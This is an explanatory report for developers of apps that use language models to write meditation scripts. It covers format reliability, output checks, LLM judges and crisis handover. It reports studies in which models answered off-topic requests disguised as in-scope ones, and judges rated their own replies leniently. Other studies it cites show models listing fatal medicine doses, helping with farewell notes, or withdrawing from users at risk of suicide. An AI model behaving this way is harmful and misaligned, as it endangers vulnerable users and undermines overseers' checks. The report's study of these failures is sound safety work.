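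Ray's larger experiment, on three small models and simple puzzles, is less alarming. Enforcing the schema cut the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%, but many of the correct answers under the looser prompt came in a form that software couldn't use. When Ray counted only usable correct answers, the share fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

This helps explain why Chavan found the opposite effect. The constraint raised accuracy there for every model that had room to improve, largely by repairing answers that were right but badly formatted, such as a price written as text instead of a number. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that constrained decoding on mathematics problems added long delays and substantially reduced performance in several settings. The effect therefore depends on the model and the task.

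These experiments on the drawbacks of constraints used small models, and none involved guidance for users. Ray suggests that large models lose less performance because formatting takes up a smaller share of their capacity, but did not test this. The results matter most for an app that runs a small model on the phone to keep what users tell it private.

Ray recommends letting the model solve the task freely and imposing the format afterwards. In the calendar experiment, this necessarily kept accuracy at 91.5%, because the software only repackaged answers the model had already given. The equivalent for a meditation is to request each sentence as plain text and format it afterwards, though each sentence still needs to be checked for truth and safety.

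### Lower temperature and pinned versions

Lowering the temperature reduces variation but doesn't remove it. *M-GATE* (2026) explains that at temperature 0, variation remains only when two options are almost equally likely. If the most likely script has no closing, a model at temperature 0 will omit the closing nearly every night.

Some newer models no longer accept a temperature setting, so the advice to "set the temperature to zero" depends on the model. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return an error when a request sets the temperature, so code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail. The newer model can also reject a request that includes the first words of the answer, which developers commonly write to start a script in the right form.

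Developers who run a downloadable model on their own servers can get identical output every time, but the model runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines Lab had reported. If a user is meant to hear the same text each evening, generating it once and storing it takes less computation.

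Pinning a version means requesting a specific dated release of a model instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer release. This prevents unexpected upgrades while the pinned release remains available. Anthropic released a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated 29 September 2025, announced its withdrawal a year later and scheduled the shutdown for 30 November 2026. A developer who pinned it from the start would have had 14 months of use and two months' notice.

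Other parts of the service can also change while the model name stays pinned. Server load varies, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced a text watermark for the output of three existing models. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint", a code meant to help developers track changes on its side. If an app stores this code with each script, its developers can later check whether a run of malformed scripts began when the code changed.

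### Counting complete scripts

A developer can measure format drift by generating many scripts from one template and counting the share that contain every required part. If each of *k* required parts appears with probability *r*, independently of the others, a script is complete with probability $r^k$, and *n* scripts in a row are all complete with probability $r^{kn}$.

If a script has ten parts and each is included 99% of the time, the whole script is complete about 90% of the time (0.99^10). The chance of 20 complete sessions in a row is about 13% (0.99^200). Raising that chance to 90% would require each part to be missing only about once in 1,900 sessions.

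Fixed text improves these odds because the model has fewer chances to leave out a part. If software always inserts seven of the ten parts and the model writes the other three, about 97% of scripts are complete, and the chance that 20 in a row are complete rises to about 55%.

In practice, parts often disappear together, as when a script stops early. If all ten parts were always present or missing together, 99% of scripts would be complete, and the chance of 20 complete scripts in a row would be about 82%. With each part present 99% of the time, that chance can therefore be anywhere from 13% to 82%, so the developer should count complete scripts instead of calculating the chance from the rates for individual parts.

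Word overlap, as Nicholson measured it, is a poor substitute for this count. A 400-word script missing its 15-word closing still shares nearly all its words with the approved version, while a complete script in new wording may share only half. A complete script can still be too long or out of order, so the test should also record the order of the parts, total playing time, technique names and any stray symbols.

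The test set should stay the same from one run to the next. For software that marks exam answers, the 2025 paper *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring* suggests scoring one fixed set of answers in every period, so that a change in the scores points to the model rather than to a new group of students. For a meditation app, the fixed set would be saved requests with different goals, lengths and notes, including some with an empty note and some with months of history.

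A small test can make scripts look more reliable than they are. If 100 scripts are all complete, up to 3% of scripts could still be faulty, and at that rate only about 54% of users would get 20 complete sessions in a row. If 600 are all complete, the fault rate is probably below 0.5%, which would give at least 90% of users 20 complete sessions in a row. Software can count the parts of a script if they are in named fields, so the main expense of the larger test is generating the scripts.

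The developer should repeat the test after any change to the prompt, template, settings or model version, and on a regular schedule in case the provider has changed something without notice. A fall from 98% to 94% means two more broken scripts in a test of 50, which could easily be chance, but 24 more in a test of 600, which almost certainly isn't.

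## Checking each script before the user gets it

A developer who tests 600 scripts learns how often a template fails, but not whether the script a user is about to hear is one of the failures. An output check inspects that script before delivery. Many developers first try the easier step of adding instructions to the prompt, such as "never mention medication".

### Why instructions in a prompt are not enough

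In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well models keep to a narrow purpose. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including MindEase, which offers wellbeing check-ins and mindfulness exercises. The MindEase prompt lists what the assistant may and must not do, gives sample answers and supplies an exact sentence for refusing any other request. Each assistant received 50 questions within its purpose and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. A model also rewrote every exam question to look like part of the assistant's job. The table gives results for seven models in English, pooled across all the assistants.

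| Model | Answered suitable questions | Refused off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

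The two best models nearly always followed the prompt, and current flagship models may do even better. But an app that writes a script while the user waits often runs on a small, fast model, and the small models in this test did worse. GPT-4o mini refused most off-topic questions, but it also refused a third of the suitable ones.

A user may put a forbidden question inside a suitable request, as in "Help me relax, and tell me if I can skip my tablet tonight". This is a more likely problem than an exam question hidden in a request for a meditation, which few people will write and which would do no harm to answer.

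Answering one question it should have refused also makes a model more likely to answer the next. Llama 3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, refused 69% of disguised questions in a fresh conversation but only 3% after it had answered one.

Lei and colleagues then added a reminder after the user's message, telling the model to go back to its standing instructions. This raised Llama 3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4% and hardly affected its answers to suitable ones. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered only 56.6% of suitable questions, down from 96.7%. A better prompt can help, but developers have to test it on the model they use, and some bad text will still get through.

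### Five kinds of output check

The table lists the checks from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What to do after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for structure and banned phrases | Missing parts, wrong length, stray symbols, listed phrases | The same idea in other words | Repair the format; swap the sentence for an approved one |
| Comparison with approved passages | Claims that no passage supports | Missing content; errors in the passages | Delete the claim or quote the passage |
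| Checklist for omissions | Absence of any item the experts listed | Items they forgot to list | Insert the approved sentence |
| LLM judge | Promises, unsuitable tone or role, instructions that are wrong for this user | Errors that also look right to the judge | Regenerate once with the criticism, then send the unmodified template |
| Human review | Faults that need clinical judgement | Rare faults among many sound scripts | Send the unmodified template now and correct the prompt later |

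Rule-based checks, such as schema validation, run in milliseconds and always give the same result for the same text. A rule that bans the word "dose" catches "skip tonight's dose" but misses "you won't need your tablet tonight". It also flags "a small dose of sunshine", though that does little harm if an approved sentence can replace it.

To compare a script with approved passages, a model first splits the script into separate claims. Software finds the closest passage for each claim, and another model call decides whether the passage supports it. That decision can be subtle. In *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health*, Waaler, Hussain and colleagues (2025) treat a source stating that physical activity can help to regulate mood as support for the claim that activity could help someone manage symptoms of depression, but not for the claim that it can cure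 depression. Most sentences in a meditation, such as "listen to the room", make no factual claim, so this check covers little of a meditation script.

Checking a script against a checklist means looking for each item the script should contain. A plain text search is enough for items whose wording the experts fixed, but if the model may reword an item, another model has to check whether the meaning is still there.

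An LLM judge can check for broader problems, such as whether a script tells a frightened listener to do something frightening. A person can check for these too, but reading a 400-word script takes about two minutes, which is too long for a user waiting to begin. People also overlook faults, as readers did in the experiment by Hussain and colleagues. Human review therefore suits stored templates and samples of past scripts better than live sessions.

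*MindfulAgents* checks its templates more strictly than the scripts users hear. When the system drafts a template, a model checks the format, the ending and the definitions of the course's terms, and corrects any errors it finds. The personalised script gets only a rule-based check of its format and ending, which would miss a definition the personalising model had distorted.

The check may be lighter to avoid keeping the user waiting. But the app already shows cards with mindfulness tips during the wait, so there may be time for one more model call to check the definitions.

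### A filter for a schizophrenia chatbot

Waaler and colleagues combined several checks in a filter for a GPT-4 chatbot that explains schizophrenia to patients and carers. The chatbot takes its information from a 12,000-word manual by a European patients' organisation. It may go beyond the manual only on basic, uncontroversial points, and must then tell the user that it has no source and that they should verify the information.

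The filter handles each reply in four steps:

1. Three judges that run on GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, read the reply. One compares it with the passage it cites, one looks for claims without a source, and one checks the tone and role. Each judge returns "accept", "warning" or "reject".
2. If any of them objects, judges that run on GPT-4 assess the reply again and give reasons.
3. If a GPT-4 judge rejects the reply, another GPT-4 call edits it, for example by adding advice to check the point with a therapist.
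4. The software passes the criticism to the chatbot, to make it less likely to repeat the mistake.

The team found by trial and error that judges with narrower tasks agreed much better with people than a single judge for all the criteria did.

To test the filter, the team first switched it off and talked with the chatbot until it began to act as an expert on diet, social interaction or activism. GPT-4 then played a user who drew it further into that role over four more messages. Three conversations for each role gave 36 replies with the filter on and 36 with it off. Three people rated each reply from 0 to 4.

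With the filter on, 29 of the 36 replies (81%) scored at least 3, compared with 3 (8%) with it off. The paper's abstract misprints the 29 as 7 and gives the pass mark as 2. At that mark, the counts would be 30 and 8, so the filter helped by either standard. All these conversations had already begun to go wrong, so the figures do not estimate how the chatbot behaves in ordinary use.

The filter also helped the chatbot recover from poor replies. Five of the nine filtered conversations included a reply that scored 0, and three of those five later returned to a score of 4. Without the filter, every conversation ended with low scores.

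The scores measure openness about sources more than accuracy. A reply with unsupported advice could earn all 4 points if it admitted that the advice had no source and told the user to verify it. That is reasonable in a chat, but a disclaimer in the middle of a breathing exercise would distract the listener, so a script writer should delete the claim instead. The raters came from a computer science department, so their scores are not a clinical judgement of safety.

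There is little evidence on how often the filter raises false alarms. The team asked the chatbot ten ordinary questions about schizophrenia. The filter flagged two of the answers, and most raters agreed both times. If the other eight answers were sound, the filter raised no false alarms, but the true rate could still be as high as about 30% because the sample is so small. The filter can also miss faults because, to save money, it doesn't send the GPT-4 judges any reply that all the GPT-3.5 judges accept.

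### How far LLM judges agree with clinicians

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), the broadest summary of the evidence, covers 134 studies. It reports moderate to strong agreement between LLM judges and experts in many settings, with large differences between tasks, scoring criteria and models. It concludes that LLM judges can complement experts but not replace them.

Structured documents are among the easier cases for an LLM judge. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), physicians and an LLM judge scored clinical intake notes, and on one dataset their scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.86. Mental health seems harder. *CQA-Eval* (2025) cites one study in which experts agreed with GPT-4o about the correctness of clinical answers 75% of the time, and another that found much lower agreement in dietetics and mental health.

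*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compares LLM judges with human experts on 1,000 mental-health conversations, each with one human reply and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The LLM judges gave higher scores than the experts overall. They were reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and sometimes unreliable on safety and relevance.

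These results give little evidence of whether a judge can catch a single bad script, because Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the 1,000 conversations before comparing judges with experts. A judge could rank the models correctly by average score and still approve a reply that tells someone to stop taking a medicine.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested whether judges could spot omissions in individual answers. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best AUC was 0.56 on 540 answers about young adults' mental health and pregnancy, and 0.66 on a larger set of general health answers. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

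Even when a judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, they identified the same omission in only 24.6% of cases. One answer concerned lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. An app that rewrote the answer from the judge's criticism would have made it longer but still left out the clinician's warning.

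DeLucia and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, a medical model called OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini, so a stronger model might do better. Their task was also harder than checking a script needs to be, because most of the judges had to work out what a complete answer should contain. With a checklist from the experts who wrote the template, the judge only has to check whether each item is there.

In one part of the experiment, judges used clinician-written checklists, and their AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. But GPT-4.1 had used the same checklists to produce the reference verdicts, so the high figures mainly reflect agreement between models about whether an item is present.

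Vague criteria may explain some of the poor results elsewhere. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns replies to users with signs of psychosis, discusses an earlier mental-health study in which judges and people hardly agreed, and suggests that the ten-point scale and overly broad criteria were to blame. More detail does not always help, though. In DeLucia and colleagues' experiment, finer scales and worked examples led the judges to flag more answers but did not make them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

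### Judges that share the writer's errors

A judge from the same model family as the writer may miss the writer's errors because the two models were probably trained on similar data. If the writer produced a false sentence because it was a likely continuation, the judge may rate it just as plausible.

A related problem is that judges may be too lenient with their own company's models. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) measured this using 50 health conversations, with the second half of the user's last message deleted. A safe reply would point out that information was missing, ask for it or avoid a definite answer. Four models replied to the shortened conversations and then judged all 200 replies.

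GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, while the other three judges rated 30% of them that way on average. It ranked second of the four models by its own ratings and third by the others' ratings. GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall, which explains part of the gap. After Afrasyab adjusted for this, a gap of about 10 percentage points remained, which could be due to chance in a sample this small. With all four models combined, the tendency to favour their own replies was statistically significant.

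The judges were also more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, who approved 52% of a sample of 50 replies. The other clinician approved 70%, and the judges approved between 66% and 84%. GPT-5.5 alone approved 17 replies that the stricter clinician rejected. Accepting a reply only if all four judges approved it reduced these to 8. An app could use the same rule, but it would need four model calls for every script.

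A judge model from another company is a sensible choice, but its errors will not be fully independent of the writer model's. In 3 of the 50 shortened conversations, all four models gave replies that a majority of the judges rated overconfident. If each model had failed at its actual rate but independently of the others, only about one in seven such experiments would have produced even one such conversation. Some conversations were evidently hard for every model. Giving the judge an approved passage or a checklist is therefore safer than relying on what it learned in training.

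### What a check does to 10,000 scripts

Suppose 650 of an app's 10,000 scripts are faulty, matching the 6.5% hallucination rate that Ni and colleagues found in answers to questions. Suppose also that a check catches 90% of the faulty scripts and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 585 | 65 | 650 |
| Sound | 468 | 8,882 | 9,350 |
| Total | 1,053 | 8,947 | 10,000 |

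About 56% of the flagged scripts are faulty. If the app replaces every flagged script with the unmodified template, and the template is sound, users receive 65 faulty scripts (about 0.7% of the total) instead of 650. If faults are independent, the chance that a user gets at least one in 20 sessions falls from 74% to about 12%. However, 468 users hear a less personal session even though their original scripts had no faults. If people read the flagged scripts instead, it would take them 35 hours at two minutes per script.

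Regenerating flagged scripts is riskier when the request itself causes the fault. Suppose a user's note about medication leads the model to write a faulty script half the time, and the app keeps generating until one passes. The share of faulty scripts among those that pass is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 9.5\%$$

If the app sends the template after the first failure, only 5% of users with such a note hear a faulty script. One retry is a reasonable compromise when a session depends heavily on personal details.

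A second check with the same 90% catch rate would leave only six or seven of the 65 faulty scripts if its errors were independent of the first check's. But if 40 of the 65 contain a false claim that both checking models classify as true, at least 40 will reach users.

As the writing model improves, a larger share of the flags become false alarms. At the 1.97% hallucination rate that Hussain and colleagues found, the same check would flag about 670 scripts, and only 27% of them would be faulty. Reviewers who find nothing wrong with about three in four flagged scripts may start to approve them without reading closely. Replacing flagged scripts automatically avoids that problem.

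The assumed catch and false-alarm rates are far better than those the judges achieved on omissions in the experiment by DeLucia and colleagues. With the judges' accuracy, a check that caught 90% of the 650 faulty scripts would flag about 9,000 of the 10,000 scripts in total. The app would then play the unmodified template nine times out of ten, leaving little reason to have a model write scripts.

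## Recognising a crisis and handing the person over

A script can pass every output check and still be the wrong response. Suppose a user types into an evening meditation app, "I've decided tonight is my last night, and I want to feel calm." The model writes a ten-minute script about a warm beach. The script has no false statements, includes every required part and has pauses of the right length. But it treats a statement of suicidal intent as a request to relax, and it leaves the user alone when another person urgently needs to know.

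The app therefore has to check the message before the model writes anything. A message like this one calls for a crisis handover, in which the app stops ordinary guidance and directs the person to human help. Some laws now require chatbot operators to have a procedure for this. Leaving the handover to the model that writes the guidance is risky, since 36% of the answers to crisis questions in the UTCO study left out something essential.

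A model can also recognise a crisis when asked to classify a message and still answer the same message badly. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2026) describes this pattern in questions that ask for information without mentioning suicide. Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered a question about fatal amounts of non-prescription medicines with a list of doses, followed by a poison helpline. The paper suggests separate detection systems that run alongside the model or ahead of it, which is the natural design for a script generator.

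### From the message to a person

The route has five steps:

1. A classifier reads everything the user types before the writing model does, including the note about the day, the imagined place and any comment after a session. It also reads recent notes together. "Couldn't sleep", "gave the cat to my sister" and "doesn't matter now" may each look harmless alone.
2. If the classifier flags the text, the software cancels the request to the writing model and holds back any script that is already waiting.
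3. The app shows fixed text that clinicians have approved, with a contact for the user's country from a checked list. The text appears on the screen with a call button, because few people can remember a number they heard once through headphones.
4. The app offers more than one way to reach a person, such as a call, a text message, a friend from the phone's contacts or the app's own staff if it has any. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues add that payment demands and usage limits should never cut off someone in a crisis.
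5. The software logs the time, the classifier's version and score, the text shown and the button pressed. A clinician can then look for missed cases and false alarms. The message itself belongs in a restricted store, away from the app's ordinary usage statistics.

Clinicians would have to approve every word of the fixed text, as with any other template. For a user in the United States, it might read as follows.

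| Moment | What the app shows |
|---|---|
| Right after the flag | "We've paused tonight's session because of what you wrote. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" The buttons are "Yes", "Not sure" and "No". Below them: "You can call or text 988 at any time." |
| After "Yes" or "Not sure" | "Thank you for telling us. Please call or text 988 now to reach a crisis counsellor. If you are hurt or might act soon, call 911." |
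| Next | "Is there someone who could come and be with you?" A button opens the phone's contacts. |
| While the user waits | A one-minute grounding exercise, with the call button still on the screen |
| After "No" | "Thank you for answering. The Help button will stay on the screen." The app offers an approved session with no generated text. |

The direct question about suicide risk follows clinical advice. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for chatbots, includes asking about this risk among the five things a chatbot should do. The crisis line number appears with the question, so a person who doesn't want to answer can still use it.

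The grounding exercise here comes after the contact and fills the minutes before someone picks up the phone. It is therefore consistent with the rule that relaxation is the wrong answer to suicidal intent, unlike the beach script, which replaced the contact.

### Missed cases and false alarms

A classifier gives each message a score, and the developer chooses the threshold score at which the handover begins. A lower threshold catches more people at risk but also interrupts more people who are not.

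OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users write something that shows suicidal planning or intent. In an app with 100,000 weekly users, the same share would be 150 people. The table compares two thresholds, using catch rates and false-alarm rates chosen for illustration.

| | High threshold (catches 80%, flags 0.3% of others) | Low threshold (catches 94%, flags 3% of others) |
|---|---|---|
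| At risk and flagged | 120 | 141 |
| At risk and missed | 30 | 9 |
| Not at risk but flagged | 300 | 2,996 |
| Share of flagged users who are at risk | 29% | 4.5% |

The lower threshold reaches 21 more people and interrupts about 2,700 more who did not need it, or roughly 128 for each additional person reached. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag does. If *M* is the harm of a missed case, *F* the harm of a false alarm and *p* the probability that the writer is at risk, the app should begin the handover when

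$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.1%. That ratio is plausible when a false alarm only means that the user reads one question and taps "No". If a flag sent the police to someone's door, a false alarm would do much more harm, and at a ratio of 20 to 1, for example, the threshold would rise to about 4.8%. A mild first response therefore lets the developer use a more sensitive classifier. The user's answer then helps separate the 141 from the 2,996, but some people at risk will answer "No", so the Help button stays on the screen.

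The VERA-MH scoring guide also treats missing a risk as worse than raising a false alarm. It gives a chatbot the worst rating, "high potential for harm", for missing a sign of risk and the middle rating for seeing risk where there is none (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*).

Experts don't always agree on which messages show a crisis. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had four people with clinical or lived experience sort 206 messages into six kinds of crisis or none. When one chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" about half the time. This disagreement was rare for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. That is fairly good news for a meditation app, because experts agree more easily on the messages that must stop the session, and the ones they disagree on are largely those for which a breathing exercise may be a reasonable response.

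GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, agreed with the experts slightly more than they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.65 against 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a classifier need not be slow or expensive. Researchers have studied false alarms less than missed crises, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most evaluations in this field have focused on emergencies. Developers should also test the classifier on many messages that express ordinary sadness, grief or dark humour.

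### What models do when they recognise a crisis

The largest recent set of clinician-written criteria comes from Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing to AI developers. For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Most have one or three user messages. For each conversation, the clinicians also settled on a list of things a good reply should do, about ten on average, and gave each a weight. Three LLM judges then checked the final replies of 25 models against these lists.

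The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Models were much better at avoiding harm than at giving help:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
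| Give the right resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps that reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| State that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The most widely reported figure is that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion for resources. In the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) summarises the research as showing that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". Readers could easily misread this as meaning that chatbots made no referral at all in a third of cases.

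Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete conversations. The model named a crisis line or emergency service in 77% of them and pointed to some kind of human help in 94.5%. The other 5.5% contained no route to a person. Since 35.3% of conversations were incomplete, that is about 2% of all the conversations in which the model recognised the crisis. Most often, the response fell short because the model made a general suggestion where the clinicians wanted a specific service or safety step.

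The 2% figure covers only the conversations in which models met every recognition criterion, about two-thirds of those that had both kinds of criteria. Failures to refer may be more common in the remaining third.

In 21% of the incomplete conversations with several turns, the model had offered a contact earlier but left it out of the last reply, so a call button should stay on the screen. Models also did no better when the danger was greater, scoring an average of 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 70.5% when the user was only thinking about it.

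Asking the model to improve its reply is only a partial remedy. Rein and colleagues took 300 conversations in which a model had preferred the clinicians' reply to its own and named what its own lacked. They gave the model that explanation and asked for a new reply. The new reply met the missing criterion only 53.2% of the time, whereas software that inserts an approved sentence meets it every time.

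The model ranking should be treated with some caution. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, and Meta's models took the top three places. A second panel of judges with no Meta model produced the same top five in the same order, so judge bias probably doesn't explain the result. Length is a more likely explanation. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and long replies have more chances to meet a criterion. It fell to seventh when scores were adjusted for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan takes space, but 747 words is a lot to read for someone in acute distress. The scores were also only weakly related to whether clinicians would have sent the reply.

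### Single messages and indirect questions

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues counted harmful replies from five models. They gave each model 2,044 messages from 12 public datasets, sending each message three times with no instructions and no earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
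|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 1.2% at most |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates look reassuring partly because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. For a handover, the self-harm column is more useful, and its rates differ more than tenfold between GPT-5 nano and Grok 4 Fast.

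Grok's harmful replies often opened with a caution or a suggestion to see a professional and then gave usable instructions. An output check that only looks for a referral would pass them. The judge's scores came within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, compared with 95% between two experts.

All five models had trouble with indirect questions. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, found a similar weakness in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants released from May 2024 to July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that most were too willing to help with farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have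 been apparent.

This matters more for a script generator than for most chatbots, because every request it receives is for creative writing. "Write me a meditation where I say goodbye to my children" could come from a parent whose children are leaving for university, or from someone planning to die. The wording doesn't show which, so the app has to ask.

### Longer conversations

Two companies have built tests with longer conversations. One is mpathic, a Seattle startup that helps AI companies stress-test their models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that fifty licensed clinicians designed mpathic's suicide benchmark of 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. The leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but had difficulty when risk was subtle or emerged slowly. According to GeekWire, even their safer replies regularly missed the standard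 clinicians would set for a real emergency. mpathic profits if AI companies decide they need more testing, but its conclusion matches that of Rein and colleagues.

In VERA-MH, a chatbot test from the mental-health company Spring Health, a language model plays 100 invented users: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations of up to 30 turns for each user. An LLM judge then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, about whether the chatbot detects the risk, asks about it, guides the person to human care, is supportive and stays within the limits of an AI.

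Bentley and colleagues tested whether clinicians would rate the conversations the same way. Six clinicians rated 90 conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. Narrow questions with fixed answers probably explain much of this agreement, since judges with vaguer criteria did far worse in the studies of output checks.

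All six raters worked at Spring Health, so the result shows only that the judge applies the company's criteria much as its own clinicians do. It doesn't show that the invented users resemble real ones, and the clinicians gave mixed ratings of how realistic those users were. The study also used an earlier version of the test with only ten invented users.

Belli and colleagues used the current version of VERA-MH to test Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. A separate study, which Rein and colleagues cite, used VERA-MH to test ten general-purpose models. These models did best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care.

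### Why the results differ

A harmful-reply rate below 1%, a median of 70.3% for resources and a ceiling of 30 out of 100 for guidance to human care can all be accurate because they measure different things.

| Test | Conversation | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | One message, with no context | A harmful or inadequate reply |
| Rein and colleagues | Usually one or three fixed messages | Each missing item on the clinicians' list |
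| VERA-MH | Up to 30 turns with a simulated user who reacts | The most serious fault in each of five areas |

A reply that kindly suggests "talking to someone" counts as harmless in the first test and earns partial credit in the second. In VERA-MH, failing to provide crisis resources when the user needs them counts as high potential for harm, however good the rest of the conversation is. Longer conversations give a model more chances to make such a mistake.

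Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested mostly small, cheap models from 2024 and 2025, which are probably closer to what a meditation app uses than the flagship models in VERA-MH.

Another reason is that evaluators usually test the model and not the app around it. VERA-MH scores only the text that the model returns, not pop-up messages or a handover to staff. Whether an app has the five-step route or a working call button would not affect its score. The developer has to test the complete app on a phone, with messages that should trigger the handover and messages that should not.

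The software around a model can also make things worse. Rein and colleagues received no text from Claude Fable 5 in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a content filter. They could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service that connected them to the model. It blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user's agitation was escalating, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Claude Fable 5.1 returned no text in 1.7% of attempts overall. A script generator that receives an empty reply should therefore show the fixed crisis text, because playing silence or repeating the request until something comes back could leave an agitated user with nothing.

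### Wrong, closed and foreign numbers

A model can hallucinate a crisis number when it writes one from memory, and the user has no reason to doubt it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models commonly gave American contacts, although the team ran the experiment outside the United States. The models had received only the message, which didn't show where the user was, but they could have replied with a question about location or named the kind of service to look for. The team warns that a closed or non-existent line can deepen a person's distress and weaken their trust.

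DistressBench would not reveal this fault in other countries, because its criteria for resources assume American services. A model could earn full marks for naming 988 and then give the same number to a user in Spain.

Fixed text prevents invented phone numbers, but the software still has to pick the right number. The app can ask for the user's country at sign-up and let them change it on the crisis screen, since people travel. Each entry in the list of crisis lines needs the number, opening hours, languages, any age limit and the date someone last called to check it. If a line is closed, the software should show one that is open or the emergency number.

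Fixed text can still go out of date, and then everyone who sees it gets the wrong information. NEDA, the eating-disorder charity behind Tessa, closed its helpline in 2023. A template approved that January with NEDA's number would have kept sending people to a line that nobody answered. If all the templates take their phone numbers from one shared list, the developer can correct a number in every template with a single change.

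### When a referral feels like a dismissal

A person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may take a fixed referral, with its standard paragraph and phone number, as a sign that the conversation is over. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues often saw GPT-4o mini answer with sympathy followed by "I can't provide the help you need" and general advice to see a professional. The judge typically gave such replies 3 out of 5. These replies do no immediate harm, but the researchers warn that they may discourage the person from seeking help again.

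*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) studied this withdrawal in OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. As simulated users sent more signals of suicide risk, the model became less likely to invite them to continue the conversation. This goes against good clinical practice, in which a counsellor stays with the person. Judd and colleagues conclude that such replies may make people feel dismissed or abandoned. They examined the model's replies but not how people felt on reading them, and other models may behave differently.

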